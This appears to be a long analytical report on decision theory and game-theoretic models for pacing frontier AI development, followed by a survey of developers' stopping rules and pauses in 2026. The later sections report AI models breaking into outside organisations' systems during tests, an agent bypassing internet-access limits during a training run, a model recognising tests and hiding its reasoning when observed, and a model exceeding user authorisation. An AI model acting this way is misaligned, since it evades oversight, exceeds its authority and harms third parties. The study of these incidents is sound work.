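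Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing assumes that firms know exactly how far they can go before a disaster becomes possible. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this assumption matters a great deal. In these experiments, a group avoids a catastrophe only if its members together contribute enough to reach a threshold. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experimental evidence that cooperation collapses when players are uncertain where the threshold is or what happens if they miss it, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

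For example, ten players might each have 20 units and lose whatever they keep if the group contributes less than a threshold. If everyone knows the threshold is 100, each player can contribute 10 and keep 10. Nobody gains by giving less while the others give 10 each, because the group would miss the threshold and everyone would lose what they had kept.

Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. The group would do best if each player gave 12.5, which would avoid the catastrophe 75% of the time and leave each player with 5.6 on average. But if the other nine gave that much, the tenth could give nothing and expect 12.5, since the chance of success would fall only to 62.5%. If all players follow their own interest, the best equilibrium in which they contribute equally has each giving about 6.4. The group then avoids the catastrophe only 14% of the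 time, and each player expects less than 2.

Mengesha explains this slightly differently, arguing that uncertainty about how others will respond makes each player doubt that the group will succeed. Both effects could occur together. AI developers would face the same difficulty if they agreed to stop short of a dangerous level of capability without knowing where it was. Each could tell itself that one more training run would probably not reach that level.

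A climate game with a few players and small stakes suggests that a precise limit, even a somewhat arbitrary one, may be easier to keep than a general agreement to avoid danger. If every developer treats crossing the limit as the end of the agreement, each can see that crossing it would matter. The game is only indirect evidence about companies that can talk, sign contracts and face regulators.

### What a developer can still rely on

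The direction of an incentive is more useful to a developer than the exact point at which it should change behaviour. In the two-firm game, the advantage of care over speed is c − 2 + p. A firm with poor estimates of c and p still knows that more danger or more trust makes care more attractive, but it does not know how strongly its rival will respond. In the race experiment, people showed no sign of responding when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, although this made Safe play much more attractive.

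Predictions about which way behaviour will shift when one quantity changes, which economists call comparative statics, hold only if the rest of the game stays the same. Greater danger alone favours care, but a capability jump that also raises the reward for speed may not. In Conitzer's game, if the players' risks are not additive, greater danger gives a player no extra reason to hold back once the other has started. A developer therefore has to check what else the jump has changed before relying on the effect of any one quantity.

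The list of incentives behind the payoff table is also useful after the numbers change. A developer can ask what a rival gains from speed if others are careful, what it gains if they are not, and whether one more careless firm adds to the danger. If a simulation or test reveals another move, the developer can add it to the list and ask the same questions again, but an equilibrium calculated without that move may no longer hold. In the race experiment, adding two strategies made an all-Unsafe race the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 60%, where an all-Safe race had also been an equilibrium.

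The usual defence of equilibrium predictions is that players who start with wrong beliefs will correct them through experience. That defence is weakest for the jumps in capability that matter most. Developers release models repeatedly, but a model with a new capability creates a new game, and they may learn little about it from a rival's past restraint. Experience with weaker models may even mislead them. If the first serious mistake is a catastrophe, the players may have no later round in which to use what they have learned.

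## Decision rules for when the right model is unknown

A developer that doesn't know which model fits its situation still has to decide when to release and how much to spend on safety. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and these rules can lead to very different decisions about the same release.

### One release, three answers

In an invented example, a developer has finished a new model and sees three possibilities: the model may be an ordinary step, it may help attackers more than defenders, or a rival may be about to release a similar model to everyone first. The developer can release now, wait, or stage the release by giving defenders access first. Each payoff combines income, safety and reputation in one number.

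| | Ordinary step | Shift towards attackers | Rival releases first | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 10 | −30 | 4 | 5.4 | −30 | 24 |
| **Wait** | 2 | −6 | −8 | 0.2 | −8 | 12 |
| **Staged release** | 6 | −12 | −1 | 3.5 | −12 | 6 |

The average gives an ordinary step a probability of 80% and each of the other possibilities 10%. A developer that maximizes expected value under these probabilities releases now. One that follows maximin chooses the option whose worst payoff is least bad, so it waits, because it then loses at most 8.

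Regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the payoff of the best option in the same situation. If the model favours attackers, the developer's best option is to wait, which loses 6. Releasing now loses 30, so its regret is 24. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is a staged release.

### Averaging over models

The usual advice is to assign a probability to each model of the situation and choose the option with the best average outcome under those probabilities. This is hard to apply here because nobody has a record of similar releases from which to estimate them.

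The developer may not need precise ones. Suppose the probability that a rival releases first stays at 10%, and the shift towards attackers has probability p. The average payoffs are then:

release now: 9.4 − 40p

wait: 1 − 8p

staged release: 5.3 − 18p

Releasing now is best if p is below about 19%, a staged release is best from there to 43%, and waiting is best above that. Two executives who put p at 5% and 15% can therefore agree to release now. If they put it at 15% and 25%, one would favor releasing now and the other a staged release.

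A rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace treats all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to prefer one. With equal weights, a staged release has the best average payoff, at −2.3. But suppose the developer divides the shift towards attackers into two cases, one where criminals misuse the public service and one where they steal the model, with the same payoffs in both. Equal weights now give the shift a probability of one half instead of one third, and waiting becomes best, even though the developer has learned nothing new.

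Defenders of averaging reply that people who refuse to state probabilities still act as if they had some. Statisticians have proved that, under fairly general conditions, an option is best under some set of probabilities unless another option, or a random mixture of options, does better in every case. With the rival's probability at 10%, a developer that stages its release acts as if p lay between 19% and 43%. This result is a good reason to work out which beliefs would justify a choice, but it doesn't help decide whether those beliefs are right. Averaging also gives no weight to situations missing from the list.

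### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in the 1940s by treating a decision as a game against nature. The rule needs no probabilities, which is also its main weakness. In the example, the developer would wait, and give up 8 in the ordinary case, even if each danger had a one-in-a-million chance. If the loss from waiting while a rival released first were 13 instead of 8, the developer would switch to a staged release, again whatever the probabilities.

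Maximin also gives no guidance when the worst case is a disaster that the developer can't influence. Suppose there is a fourth possibility in which every option loses 100, perhaps because another company causes a catastrophe. All three options then have the same worst payoff. Minimax regret still favours a staged release, because every option has zero regret in the fourth case.

Worst-case reasoning is easier to justify when an opponent wants to do harm. An attacker looks for the weakest point in a defence, so a security team has good reason to judge its plan by that point. A regulator may also want a rule that limits the damage under any plausible model.

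Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a milder version in 1989, in which the decision maker considers a range of probabilities and compares each option's worst average within that range. If the developer thinks that p is between 5% and 25%, a staged release is best, with a worst average of 0.8 against −0.6 for releasing now and −1 for waiting. If p could be as high as 50%, waiting is best, with a worst average of −3 against −3.7 for a staged release. This rule avoids the extreme caution of plain maximin, but the developer has to justify the limits of its range. The rule that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose would soften those limits.

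### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative to Wald's rule. It compares each option with the best the developer could have done in the same circumstances, so it does not favour waiting merely because some situations are bad for everyone.

However, adding an option that the developer would never choose can change its decision. Suppose it could also stop selling models for a while and assign all its staff to defence. The payoff would be −10 in the ordinary case, 3 if the balance shifted towards attackers and −10 if a rival released first. The best payoff after a shift rises from −6 to 3, which increases every other option's regret in that case by 9.

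| | Worst regret with three options | Worst regret with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 24 | 33 |
| Wait | 12 | 12 |
| Staged release | 6 | 15 |
| Work only on defence | n/a | 20 |

The developer now waits instead of staging the release, although it rejects the new option and the other three have not changed. Someone inside the company could influence the decision by proposing an option that nobody intended to carry out.

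A supporter of the rule can answer that the new option is relevant because the developer could have done much better after a shift by choosing it. That answer is reasonable if the developer could really have stopped selling models. The developer should therefore decide which options are serious before calculating regrets, although people may disagree about which ones qualify.

### Good enough over the widest range

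A developer may care more about avoiding an unacceptable result than about getting the best one. In robust satisficing, the developer sets a minimum acceptable payoff, called a floor, and chooses the option that meets it over the widest range of conditions. The table gives the highest value of p at which each option's average payoff still reaches the floor, again with the rival's probability at 10%.

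| Floor | Release now | Wait | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | never reaches it | 13% |
| 0 | 24% | 13% | 29% |
| −3 | 31% | 50% | 46% |

A staged release tolerates the widest range when the floor is 0, while waiting does when the floor is −3. For a developer that needs an average payoff of at least 3 to satisfy its investors, releasing now would be the most robust choice, so a robust choice is not necessarily a cautious one. Because the result depends heavily on the floor, a company should explain how it chose it.

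The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim turned this idea into info-gap theory, which grew out of work on the reliability of mechanical structures. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes its central question as how wrong data and models can be while an action still gives an adequate result. The decision maker starts with a best estimate, considers increasingly large errors around it, and finds the point at which each option might fall below the minimum acceptable result. i2Insights' *Managing innovation dilemmas* presents this as a way to secure essential outcomes over the widest range of surprises.

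Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and persistent critic of the method, objects that the calculation searches only near a guess, although the method is meant for situations where the guess may be badly wrong. In the worked example, once the rival's probability can vary too, the choice depends on the initial estimates, which the method is supposed to make less important. If the developer initially estimates 10% for both the shift and the rival, then with a floor of 0, a staged release tolerates an error of 14 percentage points in both estimates, while releasing now tolerates 12. If the initial estimates are instead 2% for the shift and 50% for the rival, releasing now tolerates 13 points and a staged release only 9.

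In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich also argues that info-gap is a form of maximin, since it examines the worst case within each range of error. Ben-Haim answers that conventional worst-case analysis needs a specified worst case, whereas info-gap never requires the decision maker to say how wrong the model is. The two positions are compatible. Sniedovich is right about the mathematical form, but a developer can still use the calculation to find how much error its plan can survive, though the result gives no reason to think the actual error is smaller.

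### Robust decision-making

In 1982, after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, a British task force took about two months to reach the South Atlantic. Sceptics at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, challenged the builders of its combat simulations to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The builders declined, saying their models offered insight rather than prediction. The sceptics then wondered how useful insight could be if it came from models whose predictions nobody trusted.

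Robust decision-making, developed by Robert Lempert and other researchers associated with RAND, is one way to choose a plan when the right model is unknown. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it when nobody can predict the future well. Analysts start with possible plans and look for the futures in which each would fail, instead of asking which future is most likely and then what to do about it.

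The process has five steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, options and main uncertainties, and on how these affect each other.
2. Analysts calculate how each option performs in many possible futures, often thousands.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure, which they call scenario discovery.
4. They compare what each option gains and gives up.
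5. They design new options to deal with the failures they have found, and repeat the process.

A small version of this method can be applied to the release decision. Suppose the probability of a shift towards attackers and the probability that a rival releases first can each be anywhere from 0% to 50%. With a floor of 0, a staged release succeeds in 47% of these combinations, releasing now in 43% and waiting in 10%. Scenario discovery shows that a staged release always succeeds if the shift is less than 14% likely and always fails if it is more than 33% likely. The shift is therefore the main weakness of a staged release, and the developer can try to design an option that handles it better.

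Suppose the developer adds a condition that it will stop widening access if the first users report that the model helps attackers more than defenders. This invented option scores 5 in the ordinary case, −7 after a shift and −2 if a rival releases first. It succeeds in 54% of the combinations. With the original probabilities, its average is lower, 3.1 instead of 3.5, because the condition sometimes delays a release that would have been safe. Researchers in this field call this an adaptive plan, and they call the reports that would change it signposts.

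The percentages depend heavily on which futures the analysts include. If neither probability can exceed 20%, releasing now and staging the release both succeed in every combination, so staging has no advantage. Counting combinations also treats them as equally likely, which raises Laplace's problem again. The method's defenders use such counts to show what each choice depends on, not to prove one option best, and analysts can add probabilities afterwards. Lempert (2025) argues more broadly in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems such as climate change.

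Designing new options is probably the most useful part for an AI developer. Averaging, maximin and minimax regret all rank a fixed list of options, whereas the fifth step produced a new one. But analysts can only test futures that someone has thought of.

### Gradual adoption

A developer or government may be able to learn more before committing. With the original probabilities, releasing now has an average payoff of 5.4. If the developer could first find out which of the three situations it was in, it would choose the best option for that situation and average 7.8. This information is therefore worth up to 2.4, provided that a rival does not act first.

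In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study learning across a whole economy. They model a planner who decides when each sector should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that use it can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

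The planner keeps ordinary probabilities and updates them. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. If nothing has happened after 20 years, the planner's estimate of the danger falls to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%. A sector should adopt the technology once

extra output now > chance of a disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being unable to switch back

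Half of the sectors that use the new technology cannot switch back after a disaster. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output with the new technology, so the sectors with the least to lose adopt first. The next table applies the formula to two speeds of improvement, assuming the old technology improves by 2% a year.

| Years without a disaster | Sectors using the technology if it improves by 2.6% a year | If it improves by 3.8% a year |
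|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and its benefits grow so quickly that a delay of a few years removes only a small part of their total value. This result holds only when damages are large. If a disaster destroys less in a sector than the technology produces there, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

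Firms adopt a technology too quickly when they ignore part of its harm. In an example where the damage is four times a firm's output but the firm counts only half of it, 92% of sectors use the slower-improving technology after 30 years, compared with 29% under the planner. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector would correct this. If a government can't set so many taxes, it can still improve the outcome by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

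The timetable is much less certain than the argument for going gradually. The planner learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, so waiting does not slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman note that early use might teach society more, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors, or it might add to the danger. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulators could prevent misuse.

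### Superintelligence as risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also models a single planner but reaches a very different conclusion. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Immediate launch would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

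Few people would accept such odds if they could make the technology safer first. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that reduces the chance of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. The planner should launch when that chance has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the planner launches at a 19% chance of catastrophe. If it removes half, the planner waits until the chance is 3.4%. The next table gives the best delay according to Bostrom's formula.

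| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

There is usually no reason to wait if research is very slow, and no need to wait long if it is very fast. Valuing future years less, or giving less weight to each extra year of a very long life, would lengthen the delays in this table.

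Bostrom then drops the assumption that research is equally productive at all times. He argues that researchers can learn most in the first weeks or months after they have the finished system to study, and that progress remains fast for about another year. In many of his cases, the planner therefore does best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

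He also adds safety tests. The planner starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. Leaving aside the effect of research between tests, one pass lowers the planner's average estimate to 20% and two passes lower it to 12%, while failing the first test raises it to 80%. The planner should therefore choose a policy that depends on the test results rather than set a fixed date. This works only if the planner interprets the tests correctly, which a developer cannot take for granted after METR's difficulty in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol.

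### Why the two planners disagree

Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Bostrom's differ most in what people lose by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a single representative household that never dies, so delay only postpones income. Bostrom counts the interests of people who are alive now, and some of them die each year. At his death rate, only 37% of them would still be alive after a delay of 40 years, which is roughly the time to full adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's quicker example.

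If future generations count as well, the deaths of present people no longer settle the question, because a catastrophe would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. In a note accompanying *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that he left this wider perspective for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI that he finds in *Optimal Timing* abhorrent in present circumstances.

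The two models also make different assumptions about where safety comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology never becomes safer, and people only learn over time whether it was dangerous from the start. In Bostrom's basic model, research makes the system itself safer. A planner who expects to learn a lot from having the system has a reason to build it soon, even if she then delays its release. Acemoglu and Lensman say little about how fast to develop the technology, because in their model it keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it. Their advice conflicts with Bostrom's mainly over how long to wait before wide use.

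The limit also depends on how valuable success would be. The 97% figure assumes that 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40. For someone who thinks they are only twice as good, the limit is 50%. Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner with what they consider realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop the most advanced AI if the risk could not be removed. They find that the planner's reluctance to develop it reverses only if the benefits of ever greater wealth have no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

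Bostrom's answer would also change if medicine could extend lives considerably without superintelligence. He accepts that launching 50 years from now might then make sense, but does not estimate how likely such progress is. Both models help identify these points of disagreement, but neither gives a date that a developer should adopt, because small changes in what the planner values can move the date by decades.

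### What a rival adds

All of these rules and models are for one decision maker. In the worked example, the probability of a rival's release is 10% whether the developer releases, waits or stages the release, but a real rival may respond to what the developer does.

Suppose the shift towards attackers has a probability of 20%. If the rival has a 10% chance of releasing first, a staged release has an expected value of 1.7, compared with 1.4 for releasing now. If a staged release alerted the rival and raised its chance of releasing first to 20%, the expected value of staging would fall to 1, and the developer would do better to release now. If the rival instead followed the developer's example and also gave defenders access first, its chance of releasing first might fall to zero, and the expected value of staging would rise to 2.4. The developer can't tell which of these figures applies without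 a view of what its rival wants and believes.

The rival may also be using the same rule. Suppose two similar developers each start with the original probabilities, calculate an average of 5.4 from releasing now, and release. Each is then certain to face a competing release. If the shift still has a probability of 10%, each averages 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 30, or 0.6. If both had staged their releases, and sharing the market had lowered the ordinary payoff from 6 to 4, each would have averaged 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 12, or 2.4. Neither developer's table included this outcome, because an agreement was not one of the options.

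Analysts can fix part of the problem by listing the rival's possible policies, instead of its actions, as the columns of the decision table. "The rival copies us" and "the rival releases whatever we do" would be separate columns, and the developer could apply maximin, minimax regret or any other rule to them. This is worth doing, and the developer doesn't have to forecast which policy the rival will follow. But the table still leaves out the rival's reasons for following a policy. A developer that treats every policy as possible may therefore prepare for threats that its rival has no reason to carry out. For example, a developer using maximin assumes the worst of a competitor even when that competitor would also lose from a disaster.

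Single-planner rules also leave out the value of commitment. If the developer promised to stage its release whenever its rival did, the promise might change the rival's choice. Because these rules take the rival's behaviour as given, they exclude that benefit and cannot be used to judge whether the rival would believe the promise.

Bostrom acknowledges that nobody in the real world fully controls the timing, as the planner in his model does. A leading company could use its lead to pause, but a lead of a few months would allow only the shorter pauses his model recommends. A longer pause would need an agreement or a government order, and he lists many ways those could go wrong, including secret development, a shift to military projects and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. The best release date for a planner who controls every developer may therefore be a poor target for a single company.

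## Stopping rules set in advance, and what developers did in 2026

A developer that has just finished a powerful model is badly placed to decide whether it is too dangerous, because the money is already spent, investors are waiting, and a rival may be about to release something similar. With a stopping rule, the developer makes part of that decision earlier. It names a finding, such as evidence that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and commits to halting or delaying training or release if testing produces that finding.

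A stopping rule can also give the developer a reason to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards cost 5 to build in advance and that the next model has a 40% chance of needing them. A developer with no rule may skip the safeguards and release the model anyway. Under a rule, a developer that skipped them and then finds that the model needs them has to delay the release while it builds them, and loses 30 in sales. Its average loss from skipping them is 12 (40% of 30), which is more than the 5 it would have spent to build them in advance.

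This assumes that the developer follows its rule. If breaking the rule would lose it only 15 in trust, the developer would rather break it than keep it and lose 30. It would still build the safeguards, because a 40% chance of losing 15 is an average loss of 6. If it would lose only 10 by breaking the rule, it would neither build the safeguards nor stop. A rule that a company might break can therefore still be useful, if outsiders would notice the breach and care about it.

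### What the company policies require

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with similar documents, including OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The table compares one part of each. The Anthropic column describes the policy as it stood in early 2025, before a major rewrite.

| | Anthropic, biological weapons | OpenAI, cyber attacks |
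|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make or use such weapons | "High", or the more serious "Critical" |
| Test | Trials by the company's safety staff | Tests such as ExploitBench |
| Required safeguard | Stronger protection of the model's code and blocks on dangerous answers; if these are not ready, a weaker model or a later release | High: enough protection before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
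| Exception for a rival's behaviour | Added in February 2026 | Added in 2025 |

Anthropic had to apply its policy under pressure in February 2025, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report. Safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were about to launch their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered further tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay painful. The tests produced no finding that required a longer delay, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would have responded to one.

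Both companies have since allowed for competitors that do not stop. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. OpenAI said at the time that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and that it would publicly announce any relaxed requirement.

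Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

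A firm facing a fast rival in the two-firm game reasons the same way, because stopping alone would put it behind without removing the danger. But the condition may rarely be met. Amodei writes that leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and Anthropic may not regard so short a lead as significant.

Exceptions of this kind also make each company's rule depend on whether the others keep theirs. Suppose five developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping to their rules under pressure. There is then a 41% chance that at least one will break its rule and give the others an excuse to relax theirs. OpenAI's conditions would prevent some of this, since it would have to explain itself in public.

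A company can also change a rule before it applies. In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need third-level protections, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not kept this promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and pointed to a revision of October 2024. Anthropic later added that its policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. But it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise included.

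Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends frequent revision. Research on AI risks could take decades to mature, so he thinks companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them as they find problems, much as they do with products. He suggests that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. This is reasonable for a rule that nobody has yet had to use. A revision is more suspicious when the company already expects a model to cross the threshold, because that is when the rule was meant to constrain it. The timing of a revision is therefore useful evidence. Anthropic's revision of October 2024 came about seven months before Claude Opus 4.

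### The pauses from July to September

From July 2026 onwards, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He told a podcast that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

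At about the same time, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. As Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Such tools would create option value, because without them a government could not order a slowdown even if it later decided one was necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages supporting the letter.

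On 18 August, after warning that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. *Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Rodriguez says the purpose was to tighten security and run more safety tests, and calls the decision admirable and expensive.

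Rodriguez is more critical of what followed. Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI released Astra even though the outside testers had told the company that they could not determine whether it was safe. In early August, by contrast, OpenAI had acted simply because it could not rule out a danger. A stopping rule needs to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive, and this will matter more as models get better at recognising tests.

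Anthropic also halted outside cyber evaluations that summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. A month before that report, the company had disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests.

On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it now helps to build its successors, and he thinks that a more capable swarm of agents, as poorly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could have caused catastrophic damage. He had not supported earlier calls for a pause because, he argues, developers in 2023 would have had little use for the extra time, as the models were too weak to show how a dangerous one might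 behave. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to align and protect each model, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and says it does not mean halting training. Most of his plan depends on other companies or governments, but Anthropic promised to do one part on its own by giving independent evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees. *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI the same day. Neither promise was a stopping rule, because neither named a finding that would halt anything, but evaluators with this access could see whether a company obeyed such a rule.

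OpenAI paused again in late September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's decision to stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It attributes the pause to an agent that got around limits on internet access during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, news emerged that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised. KTVU attributes that decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

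### What Anthropic delayed in November

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, announces several separate decisions, including a six-week delay that applies to training. Reports of the essay disagree about what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release.

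- Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.
- It recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. These were not yet at the standard it considers necessary for more capable models. The essay gives no length for this pause.
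- It limited the use of one frontier model by its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The passage Johnson quotes on the last two decisions does not mention six weeks. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* and Scripps News report the training delay separately from the release pause.

Anthropic delayed training the model mainly to protect its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft and to improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He also said the delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

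Amodei also announced in the essay that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step towards limiting self-improvement, and that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

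A 14-day wait would slow Anthropic only a little at present. If a new model made research 30% faster than the previous one did, Anthropic would lose about three days of progress during a 14-day wait and about three weeks during a 90-day wait. The wait would be much more restrictive if AI did most of the research and each model could quickly build the next. There could then be at most 26 generations of models a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Training time would lower all three numbers. The rule therefore slows development most in the situation that Amodei fears, provided that Anthropic doesn't shorten the wait when that situation arrives.

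### Which decisions followed a rule

The next table sorts the main decisions by whether the developer had set out in advance what would trigger them.

| Decision, 2026 | Stated reason | Set in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training (July) | The break-in at Hugging Face | No |
| OpenAI pauses one kind of training and holds back its largest run (August) | Time for security and testing, with Astra possibly Critical | Partly |
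| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (August) | Better alignment and security | No |
| OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable models (September) | An agent got around limits on internet access | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | Partly |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models (announced in November) | Misuse classifiers below the necessary standard | Partly |
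| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | More time for security and alignment | No |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait (November) | To slow AI's contribution to its own development | Yes, for future models |

The August pause at OpenAI comes closest to following a stopping rule set in advance. The *Preparedness Framework* already had a rule for Critical models, and OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra was one. OpenAI still had to choose which training to stop and for how long. With GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's misuse classifiers, each company compared a result with a standard and stopped when the result fell short. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company set its standard before seeing the result.

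The other pauses were improvised, largely because developers had written their policies for different events. The policies' cyber and biological thresholds concern what a model could help an attacker do, but no attacker was behind the break-ins in the summer of 2026. A more general rule might have covered the break-ins. For example, whenever a model acted outside its test environment, the rule could have stopped all similar training until someone could explain why.

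Another weakness of an improvised pause is that the company also decides when it ends. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone will judge when its security is good enough. The post reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. It accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but considers the dates unverifiable.

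### What the pauses cost

No developer has published a full account of what it lost by pausing. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, and it would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Epoch AI's index has a trend of 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress amounts to about 1.6 points, half the largest recent gain by a new record holder.

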